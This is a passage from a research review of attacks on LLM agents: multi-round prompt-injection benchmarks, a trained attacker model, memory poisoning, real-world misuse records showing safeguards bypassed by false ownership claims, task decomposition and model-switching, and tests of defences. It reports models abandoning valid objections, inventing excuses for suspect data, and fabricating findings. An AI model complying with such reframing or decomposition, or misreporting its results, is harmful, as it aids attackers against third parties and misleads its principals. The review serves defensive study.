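Earlier research found that chatbots refused requests less often in languages with little training data. Talokar and colleagues tested three of the agents in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu and found no consistent pattern of this kind. Compared with English, each new plan was less likely to succeed against Qwen3-Next in Hindi and Telugu, and more likely to succeed against Gemini 3 Flash in French, Ukrainian and Urdu. GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences. The agents did harmless tasks about equally well in all seven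 languages, so weaker skills in some languages weren't hiding weaker refusals. But EPFL adds that attackers who changed language between stages could be far more successful, so testing one language at a time may miss part of the risk.

### Fifteen rounds against an agent with no memory

In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, only the attacker remembers earlier rounds. In 11 of the 21 scenarios, the attacker controls part of a document, such as one answer in a vendor's questionnaire. In most of the others, it makes requests more directly. In each round, the attacker reads its earlier messages, the agent's replies and the result of an automatic check, then writes a new message. A contest ends when the attacker succeeds or after 15 rounds.

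Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles. Each of the nine pairings played five contests in each of the 21 scenarios, for a total of 945. The table gives the percentage of contests that the attacker had won by each round.

| Agent under attack | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
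| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 5.1 | 7.3 | 13.0 | 16.8 |

A one-round test would have found almost no successful attacks, and the success rate was still rising at round 15. The first-round rate was low partly because the researchers revised their scenarios to let attacks emerge over several rounds. Success also varied by attacker. Opus won 16.8 per cent of its contests as the attacker, Gemini 12.1 per cent and GPT-5.4 5.4 per cent.

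The rise alone does not prove that the attackers learned anything, because repeated attempts also raise the chance of a win. Three of the 945 first messages succeeded, and 15 independent attempts at that rate would win about 4.7 per cent of contests. A separate experiment on three scenarios provides better evidence of learning. Attackers who could read their own history won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers without it won none of 36, with the same limit of 15 attempts. Opus was the attacker in 11 of the 13 wins.

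The attackers without a history could not see the agent's replies or their own earlier messages, and may have sent much the same message 15 times. The experiment therefore shows that having a history helps the attacker, but not how much of the benefit comes from reading the replies. A third group that could see only its own earlier messages would help answer that.

Jain and colleagues also tested agents that kept the conversation in memory. With Opus attacking, the attacks' success rate fell from 57.4 per cent against fresh agents to 31.5 per cent against agents with memory. Nearly all of the drop came from one scenario, in which the agent extracts action items from meeting notes.

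| Scenario | Attacker's wins, fresh agent | Attacker's wins, agent with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting notes | 13 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Protecting a password | 13 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Reviewing a paper | 5 of 18 | 5 of 18 |
| Total | 31 of 54 | 17 of 54 |

The attackers in both columns had instructions written for an agent without memory, so those facing an agent with memory were working from a false assumption. When the researchers rewrote the instructions for an agent with memory, the attackers won 8 of 54 contests against agents with memory and 2 of 54 against agents without it. Changing the instructions had a larger effect than changing the agent's memory, and with the new instructions there was no sign that memory protected the agent.

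### Weaknesses that differ by model

The rates differ widely between scenarios. Jain and colleagues ran 60 more contests per agent on some of them, with Opus as the attacker. In one scenario, a coding assistant's context contains a previous user's password. Opus revealed it in 38 contests, GPT-5.4 in 14 and Gemini in 12. In another, the agent reviews a conference paper whose author has added forged reviewer scores to a reply. Gemini accepted the paper in 47 contests, GPT-5.4 in one and Opus in none.

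The researchers then added a paragraph to the agents' instructions, telling them to trust the main part of a task over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, the attacker's wins fell from 110 of 270 to 70. They fell from 13 of 45 to 0 in the paper review, and from 10 of 45 to 0 in a game shop where the attacker claims special authority. In the password scenario, they stayed at 18 of 45.

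This pattern makes sense because a forged score contradicts the original reviews, whereas a request that leads an agent to reveal a password need not contradict anything. All 23 attacker wins that disappeared from the paper review and the game shop had been against Gemini, so in those scenarios the paragraph repaired a weakness that the other two models had not shown. The changes in the remaining three scenarios could be due to chance. An agent with this paragraph might also ignore an honest correction that arrives late. In a pilot on ten harmless topics, 22 of 30 replies were helpful without the paragraph and 23 with it, but ten topics are too few to rule out this problem.

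Attacks seldom transferred between models because the models had different weaknesses. The team replayed the messages from 62 successful contests three times against each model. The attacks worked again in 67.2 per cent of trials on the original model and 11.8 per cent of trials on a different model. More than half of the successful transfers were attacks developed against GPT-5.4 and replayed on Gemini, where they worked in 26 of 36 trials. The rate for all other pairs combined was about 5 per cent.

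The program around a model can matter as much as the model. In a competition with 18,422 contests, every team used the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, but wrote its own attacking or defending program. The organisers' basic defence lost 29.6 per cent of its contests, while one team's defence lost 8.5 per cent. That team's agents also gave helpful answers to 97.8 per cent of harmless questions at the first attempt, although the questions came from a different set of scenarios.

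All these results have several limits. The agents had no real tools and only wrote decisions or descriptions of actions. Most combinations of attacker, agent and scenario were tested in only five contests. The automatic checks also counted some doubtful successes. In a scenario about drafting replies to support tickets, the attacker won whenever a certain referral code appeared in any reply, even one addressed to the attacker. That scenario produced 30 of the 108 wins in the main experiment. A broader check for forbidden text raised the total from 108 to 152 and made Opus look more vulnerable than GPT-5.4, so the ranking of those two models is unreliable.

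### What an outsider can observe

Other experiments on planted text also give the attacker a lot of feedback. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) let their attacking program see the user's request, the agent's tool calls and visible replies, and whether the attack succeeded after each attempt. They call these conditions deliberately permissive because a real attacker rarely knows this much and may be caught after a failed attempt.

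The attacker's skill matters a great deal when it gets this much feedback. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had teams of attacking agents share notes and their best attempts while searching for text that would make a model call an unrelated tool. More capable attackers were more successful against every model tested, including models that had done well on public benchmarks. The tool calls were harmless by design, so the experiment measures whether a model follows planted instructions but doesn't test whether it would take dangerous actions. The Google DeepMind team also switched off the safeguards that normally surround its Gemini models.

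An attacker who cannot observe the victim's agent may be able to practise on a copy. In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) refined planted text against Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, and fully succeeded on five of nine targets. Because anyone can obtain such a product, an attacker could practise in private and send the victim only the version that worked, so the victim's operator would never see the failed attempts.

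### Slingshot

*David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) describes an attack method centred on rehearsal. The attacker, Slingshot, is a small language model that sends messages to a larger agent to get it to misuse its tools. Slingshot has no tools of its own and no list of what the agent can do. It receives only the conversation and shortened tool results, and has at most three turns.

The researchers trained Slingshot by reinforcement learning on 70 tasks, with no examples of successful attacks. The main reward came when the agent made the forbidden tool calls, which a program could check. A judge added a smaller reward for a coherent strategy. The total reward was halved if the judge detected a refusal, and cut by 60 per cent if the agent ended the conversation.

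The researchers then tested Slingshot on 41 other tasks, with 100 attempts at each. Against Qwen2.5-32B, the model it had attacked in training, its success rate rose from 1.7 per cent before training to 67.0 per cent after. On tasks it solved at least once, Slingshot needed an average of 1.3 attempts, compared with 52.3 before training. The success rate before training was so low because the researchers chose test tasks on which the untrained attacker almost always failed.

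Slingshot learned to send short, command-like messages of about 70 tokens, rather than the elaborate social engineering Nellessen and Kachman had expected. Allowing three turns instead of one added little, as the one-turn version reached a peak success rate of 73.1 per cent during training, compared with 77.4 per cent for the three-turn version.

Results on other models varied widely. The one-turn version of Slingshot succeeded in 57.8 per cent of attempts against DeepSeek V3.1 and 56.0 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Flash. An untrained attacker with plain instructions had already reached 40.7 per cent against Gemini, so training explains only part of that result. Against Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5 Nano and Claude 3 Haiku, Slingshot succeeded in at most 1.0 per cent of attempts.

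### Why one attacker needed 15 rounds and another needed one

Slingshot's results don't conflict with those of Jain and colleagues, even though Jain and colleagues' attackers won almost nothing in the first round. The agents in their main experiment started each round with no history, so every win there also came from a single message that worked on its own. Neither result is evidence that an agent gives in to slow persuasion.

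The main difference is that Slingshot found a working method during training, while the attackers in the 15-round contests had to search for one during the test. This agrees with the replay experiments on effective horizons, in which the last few messages of a finished attack were often enough to succeed. Counting only the turns in the final conversation greatly understates the effort Slingshot needed.

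The targets differed too. Slingshot trained against a 2024 model, and its short commands almost never worked against some other models. The attackers in the 15-round contests faced stronger models, in scenarios the researchers had adjusted so that first attempts would rarely succeed.

Slingshot's training may also have discouraged persuasion, because three turns leave little room for it and an attack that recovered after a refusal earned only half the reward. Trained attackers tend to repeat themselves anyway, since rewarding only success does not encourage the search for a second method once one works. Damianakis and Psounis point to two other examples: RL-Hammer, which tends to settle on one pattern, and OpenAI's GPT-Red, which narrowed to one class of strategies when it trained against a single defender.

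The method an attacker learns from an agent's replies may not be the only one that works, or the best. When *AutoPI* tried every technique in a published list against Qwen3.6-35B, more than 90 per cent of the techniques succeeded at least once. None of the rival attackers succeeded with more than 65 per cent of them. Damianakis and Psounis also cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general attacker in 60 per cent of scenarios, but only 36 per cent when the attacker had to use one particular technique, so the general attacker had evidently missed a more effective technique.

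Slingshot therefore shows that short commands were enough against its target, but not that persuasion over many turns would have failed. To test such persuasion, researchers could train the same attacker against a recent model with a limit of 15 turns, remove the penalty for early refusals, and reward the attacker for finding different methods.

### Attacks spread over a long task

An agent that works for a long time gives an attacker more chances to influence it. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of attack over long tasks, using 644 cases in 28 simulated settings. In two of the attacks, the attacker is the user, who either persuades the agent to do a forbidden task or leads it through a chain of harmless-looking tool calls. In the other three, the attacker plants text in what the agent reads. The planted text can gradually change the agent's objective, add a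 second task, or enter the agent's memory. For example, a shopping agent meant to find the cheapest printer might read a series of product descriptions that all favour one brand, and end up buying that brand at a higher price.

Resistance to one kind of attack did not reliably predict resistance to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never carried out a second task that the attacker had planted, but attacks through its memory succeeded in 38.8 per cent of cases and attacks using chains of tool calls succeeded in 73.3 per cent. The same three kinds of attack succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 21.5, 51.3 and 94.6 per cent of cases, respectively.

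Jiang and colleagues also compared planting a second task over several steps with planting it all at once. Using several steps raised the success rate from 62.5 to 79.9 per cent on GPT-4o and from 2.1 to 21.5 per cent on GPT-5.1. The rate barely changed on Gemini 3 Flash, from 41.0 to 43.1 per cent, and stayed at zero on Claude. But the single-step attack used a fixed and widely known message, while the longer attack adapted to the agent's behaviour, so the comparison does not separate the effect of length from the effect of adaptation. A fair test would also let the attacker adapt the single message.

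### Attacks through long-term memory

Criminals have exploited agents' long-term memory by writing false authorisations into memory files. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes attackers who can write directly to the stored data, those who can only talk to the agent, and those who control outside material that the agent reads. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises much of the earlier research for assuming that the attacker could reach the memory store or log in as the user. In more recent experiments, the attacker controls only a document or a tool result.

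Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, divide such an attack into three steps. The agent has to store the false memory, retrieve it in a later session, and act on it:

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(used, if retrieved)

Researchers planted text in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code to try to make an assistant store a false fact about its user. An attacking program had improved the text beforehand by testing which versions led an assistant to store the false fact. When that fact concerned actions with tools, GPT-5.5 stored it in 91.5 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.5 per cent.

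Success in the later steps depended mostly on the subject of the new conversation. When the subject was related to the false memory, a separate model that selects memories retrieved the false one 94 to 98 per cent of the time, and the agents acted on it in 60 to 89 per cent of those cases. When the subject was unrelated, the model retrieved the false memory 13 to 18 per cent of the time. Claude was protected almost entirely by the first step, since it still acted on 60 per cent of the relevant memories retrieved. Across all three steps, the attack succeeded on 3.0 to 66.0 per cent of related tasks, depending on the model, and on at most 5.0 per cent of unrelated tasks.

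The memory system also makes a large difference. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted text in one tool result during an agent's first session and followed it through later sessions. They tested the agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, with each of five memory systems. The first four columns of percentages in the table are for ordinary planted text, and the last is for text that a program had improved for the memory system being tested.

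| Memory system | Runs in which it stored the text | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later sessions in which the attack succeeded | Runs with at least one later success | Same, with improved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 45.7 | 71.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 24.7 | 30.1 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 16.7 | 50.5 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 14.5 | 39.8 |
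| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 38.7 | 66.7 |

Four of the systems stored the text almost every time, but they differed widely in how often they retrieved it. Graphiti keeps a full record of each session but gives the agent only short facts drawn from it, which can leave out the planted instruction. Such differences make a single average hard to interpret. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), for example, reports an average success rate of 50.46 per cent for six classes of memory attack on two agents, but an agent with a different memory system could be much more or less vulnerable.

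Most tests of this kind start with an empty memory, which probably exaggerates the danger to an agent that has been in use for months. Yang and colleagues therefore ran a set of mixed tasks with and without about 50 earlier harmless conversations in memory. The attack succeeded less often on all five systems when those conversations were present. With Letta, the share of later sessions that retrieved the planted text fell from 55.7 to 7.9 per cent, and the attack never succeeded in a later session. With Memora, the attack succeeded in only 5.3 per cent of later sessions, but 45.2 per cent of runs still had at least one success. One success may be enough for the attacker if the planted instruction is to send a customer's payment to the wrong account.

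The planted text also spread, because when an agent retrieved and followed the instruction, the memory system could store a record of that session, creating a second copy. With the improved text on Letta, about half of the sessions that retrieved the instruction received both the original and a later copy. An operator who deleted the original entry would still have to find the copies.

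## Records of real attackers

In the experiments, researchers set the attacker's goal and budget and recorded every failure, whereas real attackers choose their own goals. The public knows about real attackers from files they left behind, accounts that AI companies closed, and break-ins that investigators examined. These records are good evidence that a method is used outside the laboratory, but they are not a reliable guide to how often it works because most failures go unrecorded.

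### Who can see what

The most direct record is the prompt log that coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave on the computer where they run. Only the attacker and people who get access to that computer can read it. A log can show an attacker moving from one company's model to another's, a move neither company would see in full.

AI companies can examine activity on their own services and can often link sessions and accounts. They usually cannot follow the output once an attacker takes it elsewhere, and they cannot see everything on their own services either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on cases from the previous eight months, describes a political hacker who worked for a month entirely on stolen access keys, so the attacker's requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. Another group hid its requests by using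 a service that retained no data.

Incident investigators can examine a victim's servers, accounts and stolen files to establish whether an attack did any harm, but the attacker's conversation with a model is seldom on the victim's computers. Some companies hold more than one kind of record. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), for example, draws on the work of the company's incident responders, data from Gemini and the company's own research.

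Most of the attackers in these records ran their own agent and used it against other people, whereas the furniture shop's customer talks to an agent that belongs to the shop. These attackers had to get past the model's refusal training and the AI company's filters, but they faced no separate operator's controls, such as a refund limit or a manager's approval. They could also clear the history, rewrite the agent's standing instructions and approve its tool calls themselves.

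### What the logs contained

In August 2026, Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, published a study of prompt logs from attackers' machines. Most of the time, the attackers reframed the work by giving the model a reason to think it was allowed. Many claimed to own the equipment they were attacking, and the models often accepted this without proof. Others described the work as a security competition or as part of a bug bounty, a programme in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. The study found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks.

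Operators also split risky work across several sessions and files, a technique called decomposition. The most developed example is Hephaestus, a toolkit that carries out intrusions unattended. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports Oasis Security's analysis of the toolkit, which has more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 numbered playbooks, each covering one stage of an intrusion. No agent receives the whole objective, so a filter that read one agent's entire conversation would have had only a fragment of the attack. The instructions also use neutral language. Talos found little or no sign that the models resisted.

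A Russian-speaking fraudster stored a note in an agent's persistent memory saying that every target was approved in advance, so the agent had this claim at the start of each new session. The fraudster owned the memory and could write to it directly, unlike the outsiders in laboratory studies of memory attacks, who had to sneak their text in.

Another operator's settings file approved 121 kinds of command in advance. This lets the agent act without asking its user, but it doesn't make the model less likely to refuse, which was the purpose of the fraudster's note. Requiring the user's approval also provides no protection when the user is the attacker.

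Talos describes its material only as "a significant corpus". It does not give the number of operators or say how many used each method, so its statement that ownership claims were among the most common methods is only an impression.

Its conclusion that safeguards "did not provide much protection" also doesn't fit some of its own cases. In several logs, a model refused to test a company's systems without proof of authorisation. One model refused to run an exploit against a live website and to build a form for stealing passwords, though in other conversations it accepted the same operator's unsupported claim of ownership. Another operator spent a long time trying to persuade a model to attack Telegram apps, then gave up and switched to an uncensored model, which did the work.

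Some of the cooperation that Talos recorded was probably appropriate. One workspace apparently belonged to a researcher working on a real bug bounty, with a list of permitted targets and a longer list of restrictions. A model that refused everyone who claimed to have permission would have refused this researcher too. The models had no way to tell true claims of permission from false ones.

### An objection withdrawn and an objection too late

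Two of the Talos cases are detailed enough to follow step by step.

In five sessions, one operator used an AI agent to build and run a bulk-mail system. The system sent, or was meant to send, real messages to tens of millions of old addresses, and treated each delivery as a sign that the mailbox was still active. When the operator asked whether this was legal, the model replied that the practice was close to phishing. It said that cleaning a company's own mailing list was different from writing to strangers, and that a message about an "account update" implied a relationship that might not exist.

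The operator disputed the legal point. The model partly conceded but kept its main objection, that the messages were deceptive. The operator then claimed that the recipients were former users of the operator's own website. The model dropped its objection completely and called the subject lines accurate. It also made up an innocent explanation for the names of the address lists, several of which suggested that the addresses belonged to other companies' customers.

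Talos found that from 2009 to 2011 the website collected people's address books and invited their contacts without consent. The model may not have known this, but elsewhere in the logs the operator had described the lists as separate audiences from other sources. Comparing the new claim with those statements would have been enough to cast doubt on it.

This case differs from the STAR experiments, in which a refusal in the history made later compliance less likely. Here the model's objections were still in the conversation, but the model complied after one more message. A single conversation cannot contradict an average. It also cannot show that the last claim would have worked alone, because the operator had already spent several messages arguing. Researchers could test this by replaying the conversation with and without the earlier argument.

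The other operator asked for a tool for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops responding, and said it was for testing the protection on a home network. After some discussion of the targets, the model wrote the tool. The operator then complained that machines were failing to connect, mentioned Android televisions, and told the model to remove an authentication step. The model began to object, and its objections grew stronger as the conversation continued. The operator insisted that the devices were virtual machines for simulating traffic. The model did not give in, but the operator already had the basic tool.

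The operator seems to have revealed the real purpose by accident while asking for repairs, whereas in laboratory escalation the attacker plans the small steps. When the model wrote the tool, the conversation contained only a plausible story about a kind of program that honest engineers also use, so a better filter on the first few messages might not have helped. The late refusal was still useful because the operator understood little about programming and needed the model's help to fix every fault. A skilled attacker would not have needed that help.

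It's unclear how much harm the tool did. Mascellino writes that the operator was "eventually controlling" nearly 2,000 Android televisions, which suggests that the tool took them over. Talos says only that the operator seemed to control them already.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known real case of decomposition. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected intrusions by a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

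Human operators chose the targets. A program divided each intrusion into technical tasks, such as looking for weaknesses, checking passwords and extracting data, and assigned them to several instances of Claude Code. The program kept track of the attack, collected the results from different sessions and used them to select the next requests. The operators stepped in at a few points, for example to approve the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. They also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were carrying out defensive tests.

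Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It bases this on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests but does not set out the calculation. The figure is not a success rate. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate in isolation. This is plausible for a scan for weaknesses, which security testers run every day, but less plausible for some later tasks, such as creating a hidden account on a victim's system and sorting stolen data by its intelligence value. The attackers' claim to be a security firm may have made even these seem acceptable, and Anthropic describes this role-play as the key to getting Claude to take part. The campaign therefore combined decomposition with reframing,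 and the account cannot show how much each contributed. DecompBench has the same problem, because the parts of each split task came with a routine business reason.

Anthropic eventually detected the group through its sustained activity rather than any single request. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. It suggests that attackers probably use other companies' models in the same way, but acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude.

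### What attackers do after a refusal

Laboratory attack programs respond to a refusal by backing up, rewording or starting again. Real attackers do much the same, but they can also switch to another company's AI.

Google describes an attacker who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised system. Gemini declined, but it gave useful help when the attacker presented the task as a competition exercise, and the attacker kept using that pretext for several weeks. As in the experiments by Jain and colleagues, this attacker could apply what they learned in one conversation to the next. In November 2025, Google reported that other attackers had posed as students or security researchers for the same purpose.

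Other attackers split a forbidden request into parts. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of Russian-speaking criminals who asked ChatGPT directly for malicious programs. When it refused, they asked for component code instead, using a few accounts and returning to the same code in different conversations. The components were not harmful in themselves. OpenAI believes the criminals assembled them into malware elsewhere but could not verify this.

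OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company's models "consistently refused outright malicious requests", and that most of the activity the company observed consisted of otherwise innocent-looking requests. This and Talos's finding can both be true, although they seem opposed. Attackers stop making blunt requests once they learn that these fail, so a high refusal rate for blunt requests is weak evidence of how much help the attackers obtained in total.

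Anthropic's September report gives a refusal rate for a real attacker, which is rare. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian attacker who was building tools to spy on people inside Iran. The safeguards worked less consistently when the attacker broke the work into fragments and spread it over later, smaller sessions. This fits the laboratory results on split tasks, but Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the fragments, so the size of the difference is unknown.

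The same report describes attackers who overcame refusals with less effort. Claude refused to produce a report for a Chinese security operation, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. A company selling election manipulation in Malaysia received several full or partial refusals and negotiated milder wording until it could continue. A group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons hid the purpose of its software and divided the work between sessions. The safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

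An attacker refused by one model may also turn to another. One platform for biology researchers automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. The company whose model refused would record a successful refusal, although the attacker may have got everything they wanted from another model.

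The largest search in these records came from an AI laboratory that was trying to copy Claude's abilities. It sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the model's hidden reasoning. The vast majority failed, and the laboratory then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. The method resembles the training of Slingshot, which also involved a long search followed by the reuse of whatever succeeded, although the laboratory wanted Claude to disclose information rather than take an action. Its search is also a reason not to conclude from the Talos logs that real attackers use only crude methods, since the people in those logs often had no need for anything better.

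### Attacks on other people's agents

A few attackers manipulated someone else's agent. In the clearest case, a Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which then disclosed the credentials it held, including access keys for several companies' models. A later campaign from the same infrastructure targeted about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, using the same approach with small changes for each target. Anthropic does not report how many of these attempts succeeded. The attacker's stated aim was to reach an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt to do so failed.

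None of these cases involves a customer who persuades a company's service agent to break its rules. Such cases may still occur without becoming public. The company would hold the log of the conversation, but it may not notice that the customer got a refund they weren't entitled to, and it has little reason to publish how it happened.

### Mapping misuse to the ATT&CK framework

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) contains the largest set of numbers on real misuse. The authors work at Anthropic and studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized each account's activity and matched the techniques in the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do to computer systems. This produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 of the catalogue's broad tactics.

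Most of the activity was preparation. The attacker used Claude to develop tools such as malware in 69 per cent of the accounts, but used it for lateral movement, or going from one computer to another inside a victim's network, in only 6.5 per cent. The team gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33.5 per cent in the first half of the year to 56.1 per cent in the second.

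Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to this rise. A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Let s be the true share of high-risk attackers, and let d_H and d_L be the chances that the company detects a high-risk and a low-risk attacker. The share of high-risk attackers among those it detects is:

observed share = s × d_H / [ s × d_H + (1 - s) × d_L ]

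Suppose that 30 per cent of attackers are high-risk and the company detects 40 per cent of each kind. The high-risk share of detected attackers is then also 30 per cent. If the company improves its detection of high-risk attackers to 80 per cent and still detects 40 per cent of the others, that share rises to 46 per cent, even though the attackers have not changed. The team also included only real accounts with enough detail to map. If more active attackers left more detail, the sample would overstate how active the typical attacker is.

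Guru and colleagues have some evidence of a real change, since more attackers in the second half asked for help with work inside networks they had already entered. But this evidence comes from the same selected accounts, so the increase may only reflect a change in which attackers the company caught.

A more basic limit of the mapping for studying manipulation is that ATT&CK classifies what attackers do to their victims, not how they get a model to help. An account that obtained malware with one blunt request could receive the same label as an account that needed 50 carefully divided sessions. The 13,873 observations therefore do not measure how common escalation, reframing or decomposition is.

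The framework also lacks a category for orchestration, the arrangement of many steps into one automated attack. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers each used. Its techniques were ordinary, and the danger came from the program that connected them. Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories for this kind of behaviour, and report that Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE.

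### Why the cases cannot be turned into rates

Each kind of record leaves out certain attackers. Talos could study only attackers who left their logs where someone could find them, which it attributes to their mistakes. AI companies can describe only the attackers they caught. Attackers who delete their logs and avoid detection by the companies appear in neither record, and they probably also manipulate models more carefully than those who do.

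Companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September report covers the most notable and novel cases it has identified, which "aren't typical misuse", so counting them would not show how common each kind of misuse is.

Commercial interests may also influence the choice. Cisco sells security products, and the Talos study advises organisations to use AI agents in their own defence. Google sells incident response. Anthropic uses its account of the espionage campaign to argue that Claude's abilities are also crucial to defenders, and OpenAI stresses that its models gave criminals nothing new. These interests don't make the reports false, and Anthropic published several failures of its own safeguards. The reports are more credible where they agree, because their publishers have different interests. A security vendor benefits when an AI company's safeguards look weak, which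 hurts the AI company, yet both describe attackers who claimed a legitimate role and divided up their work.

The most important thing missing from the records is the number of attempts. If investigators find 20 conversations in which a false claim of ownership worked, the success rate is 80 per cent if attackers tried it 25 times and 0.08 per cent if they tried it 25,000 times. The cases therefore cannot show whether reframing works better than decomposition, even if one appears more often. If attackers often claim ownership, it may be because the claim works or because it takes only a few seconds to type. The cases also cannot show which company's model is safest, since a company that investigates more thoroughly will have more misuse to report.

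Talos found no sophisticated encoding, but it had no random sample and gives no total, so we cannot infer how rare the method is among attackers. If a random sample of 100 attackers had included no case, we could be fairly confident that at most about 3 per cent of all attackers used it, because at any higher rate the chance of finding none would be below 5 per cent.

However, one well-documented case is enough to show that attackers use a method. Such cases show that attackers have used false claims of authority, work divided between sessions and agents, permissions stored in memory, and moves from one model to another. This matters when deciding which defences to prioritise, even though nobody can say what share of attacks uses each method.

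## Tests of defences

A defence can inspect a single message, a single action, a whole conversation, everything one user has done, or activity across many accounts. The table shows what a defence could in principle detect from each.

| What the defence receives | Escalation | Reframing | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | Only a message that openly asks for something forbidden | Familiar role-play or claims of authority, but not whether they are true | No |
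| One proposed action | The action that crosses a fixed limit | A forbidden action that follows from a false claim, but not the claim | Only if a rule also counts earlier actions |
| One conversation | Yes | Yes, if the user's story changes | Yes, if all the parts are in that conversation |
| All of one user's sessions | Yes, including repeated attempts | Yes, including different stories in different sessions | Yes, if one account makes all the requests |
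| Several accounts or providers | Yes | Yes | Yes, including parts sent to different models |

Many defences miss an attack even when they have enough evidence to detect it. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave Llama Guard 3 complete conversations in which an attacker had split a harmful goal into harmless-looking questions. The filter missed 99.8 per cent of these conversations.

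### One message at a time

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the same filter could tell harmful parts of divided tasks from harmless ones. The harmful parts came from biology questions that leading models refuse, and the harmless parts from questions they answer. The measure was AUC, the chance that the filter ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The filter scored 0.60 on divided tasks and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. Extra training on a fifth of the material raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

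This test favoured the defender, because the filter had trained on attacks from the same source and the attacker did not adapt to the filter. Even so, divided tasks remained harder to detect. Better training cannot completely eliminate this difference if a part of the task really is harmless.

Joining the messages of a conversation together may not help a detector trained only on single messages. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) tested such a detector on 2,400 recorded conversations, cutting off the longer ones after 512 tokens. The detector reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.704. A detector that flagged every conversation would score about 0.67, because about half of them were attacks.

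### Permission limits and checks on one action

A permission limit is a fixed rule about what the agent may do. A program outside the model checks each tool call against the rule and blocks any call that breaks it, whatever the user intends.

Wang and colleagues tested one such system, AgentSpec, as a comparison for their own defence, DART. AgentSpec's rules blocked any action that would change something belonging to a person or account outside an approved list. In a simulated office chat service with planted instructions, the rules reduced attack success to zero on all six models. They also blocked a lot of harmless work, because the researchers had based the approved list on one model's normal behaviour and other models did the same jobs differently. The usefulness score on harmless tasks fell to 40 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B and 10 per cent on Mistral-Small-24B. Rules written for one set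 of tools also rarely worked with another.

On MT-AgentRisk, the benchmark of harmful tasks spread over several turns, the rules never blocked anything, and attack success stayed between 80 and 100 per cent. Wang and colleagues conclude that checks on individual actions cannot stop harm that emerges only from a sequence. Their evidence supports this for rules that check each call separately. Rules can also keep a running total, as the payment program does for refunds on an order, but the rules tested did not.

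The attacks came from existing benchmarks, so the attacker did not know the rules or adapt to them. Knowing the rules should help an attacker less here than with other defences, because a customer who knows about a $100 cap still cannot exceed it if the program enforces it correctly. The main weakness of permission limits is that they do not prevent harm that the rules allow, such as disclosing the two averages that revealed Dana's salary.

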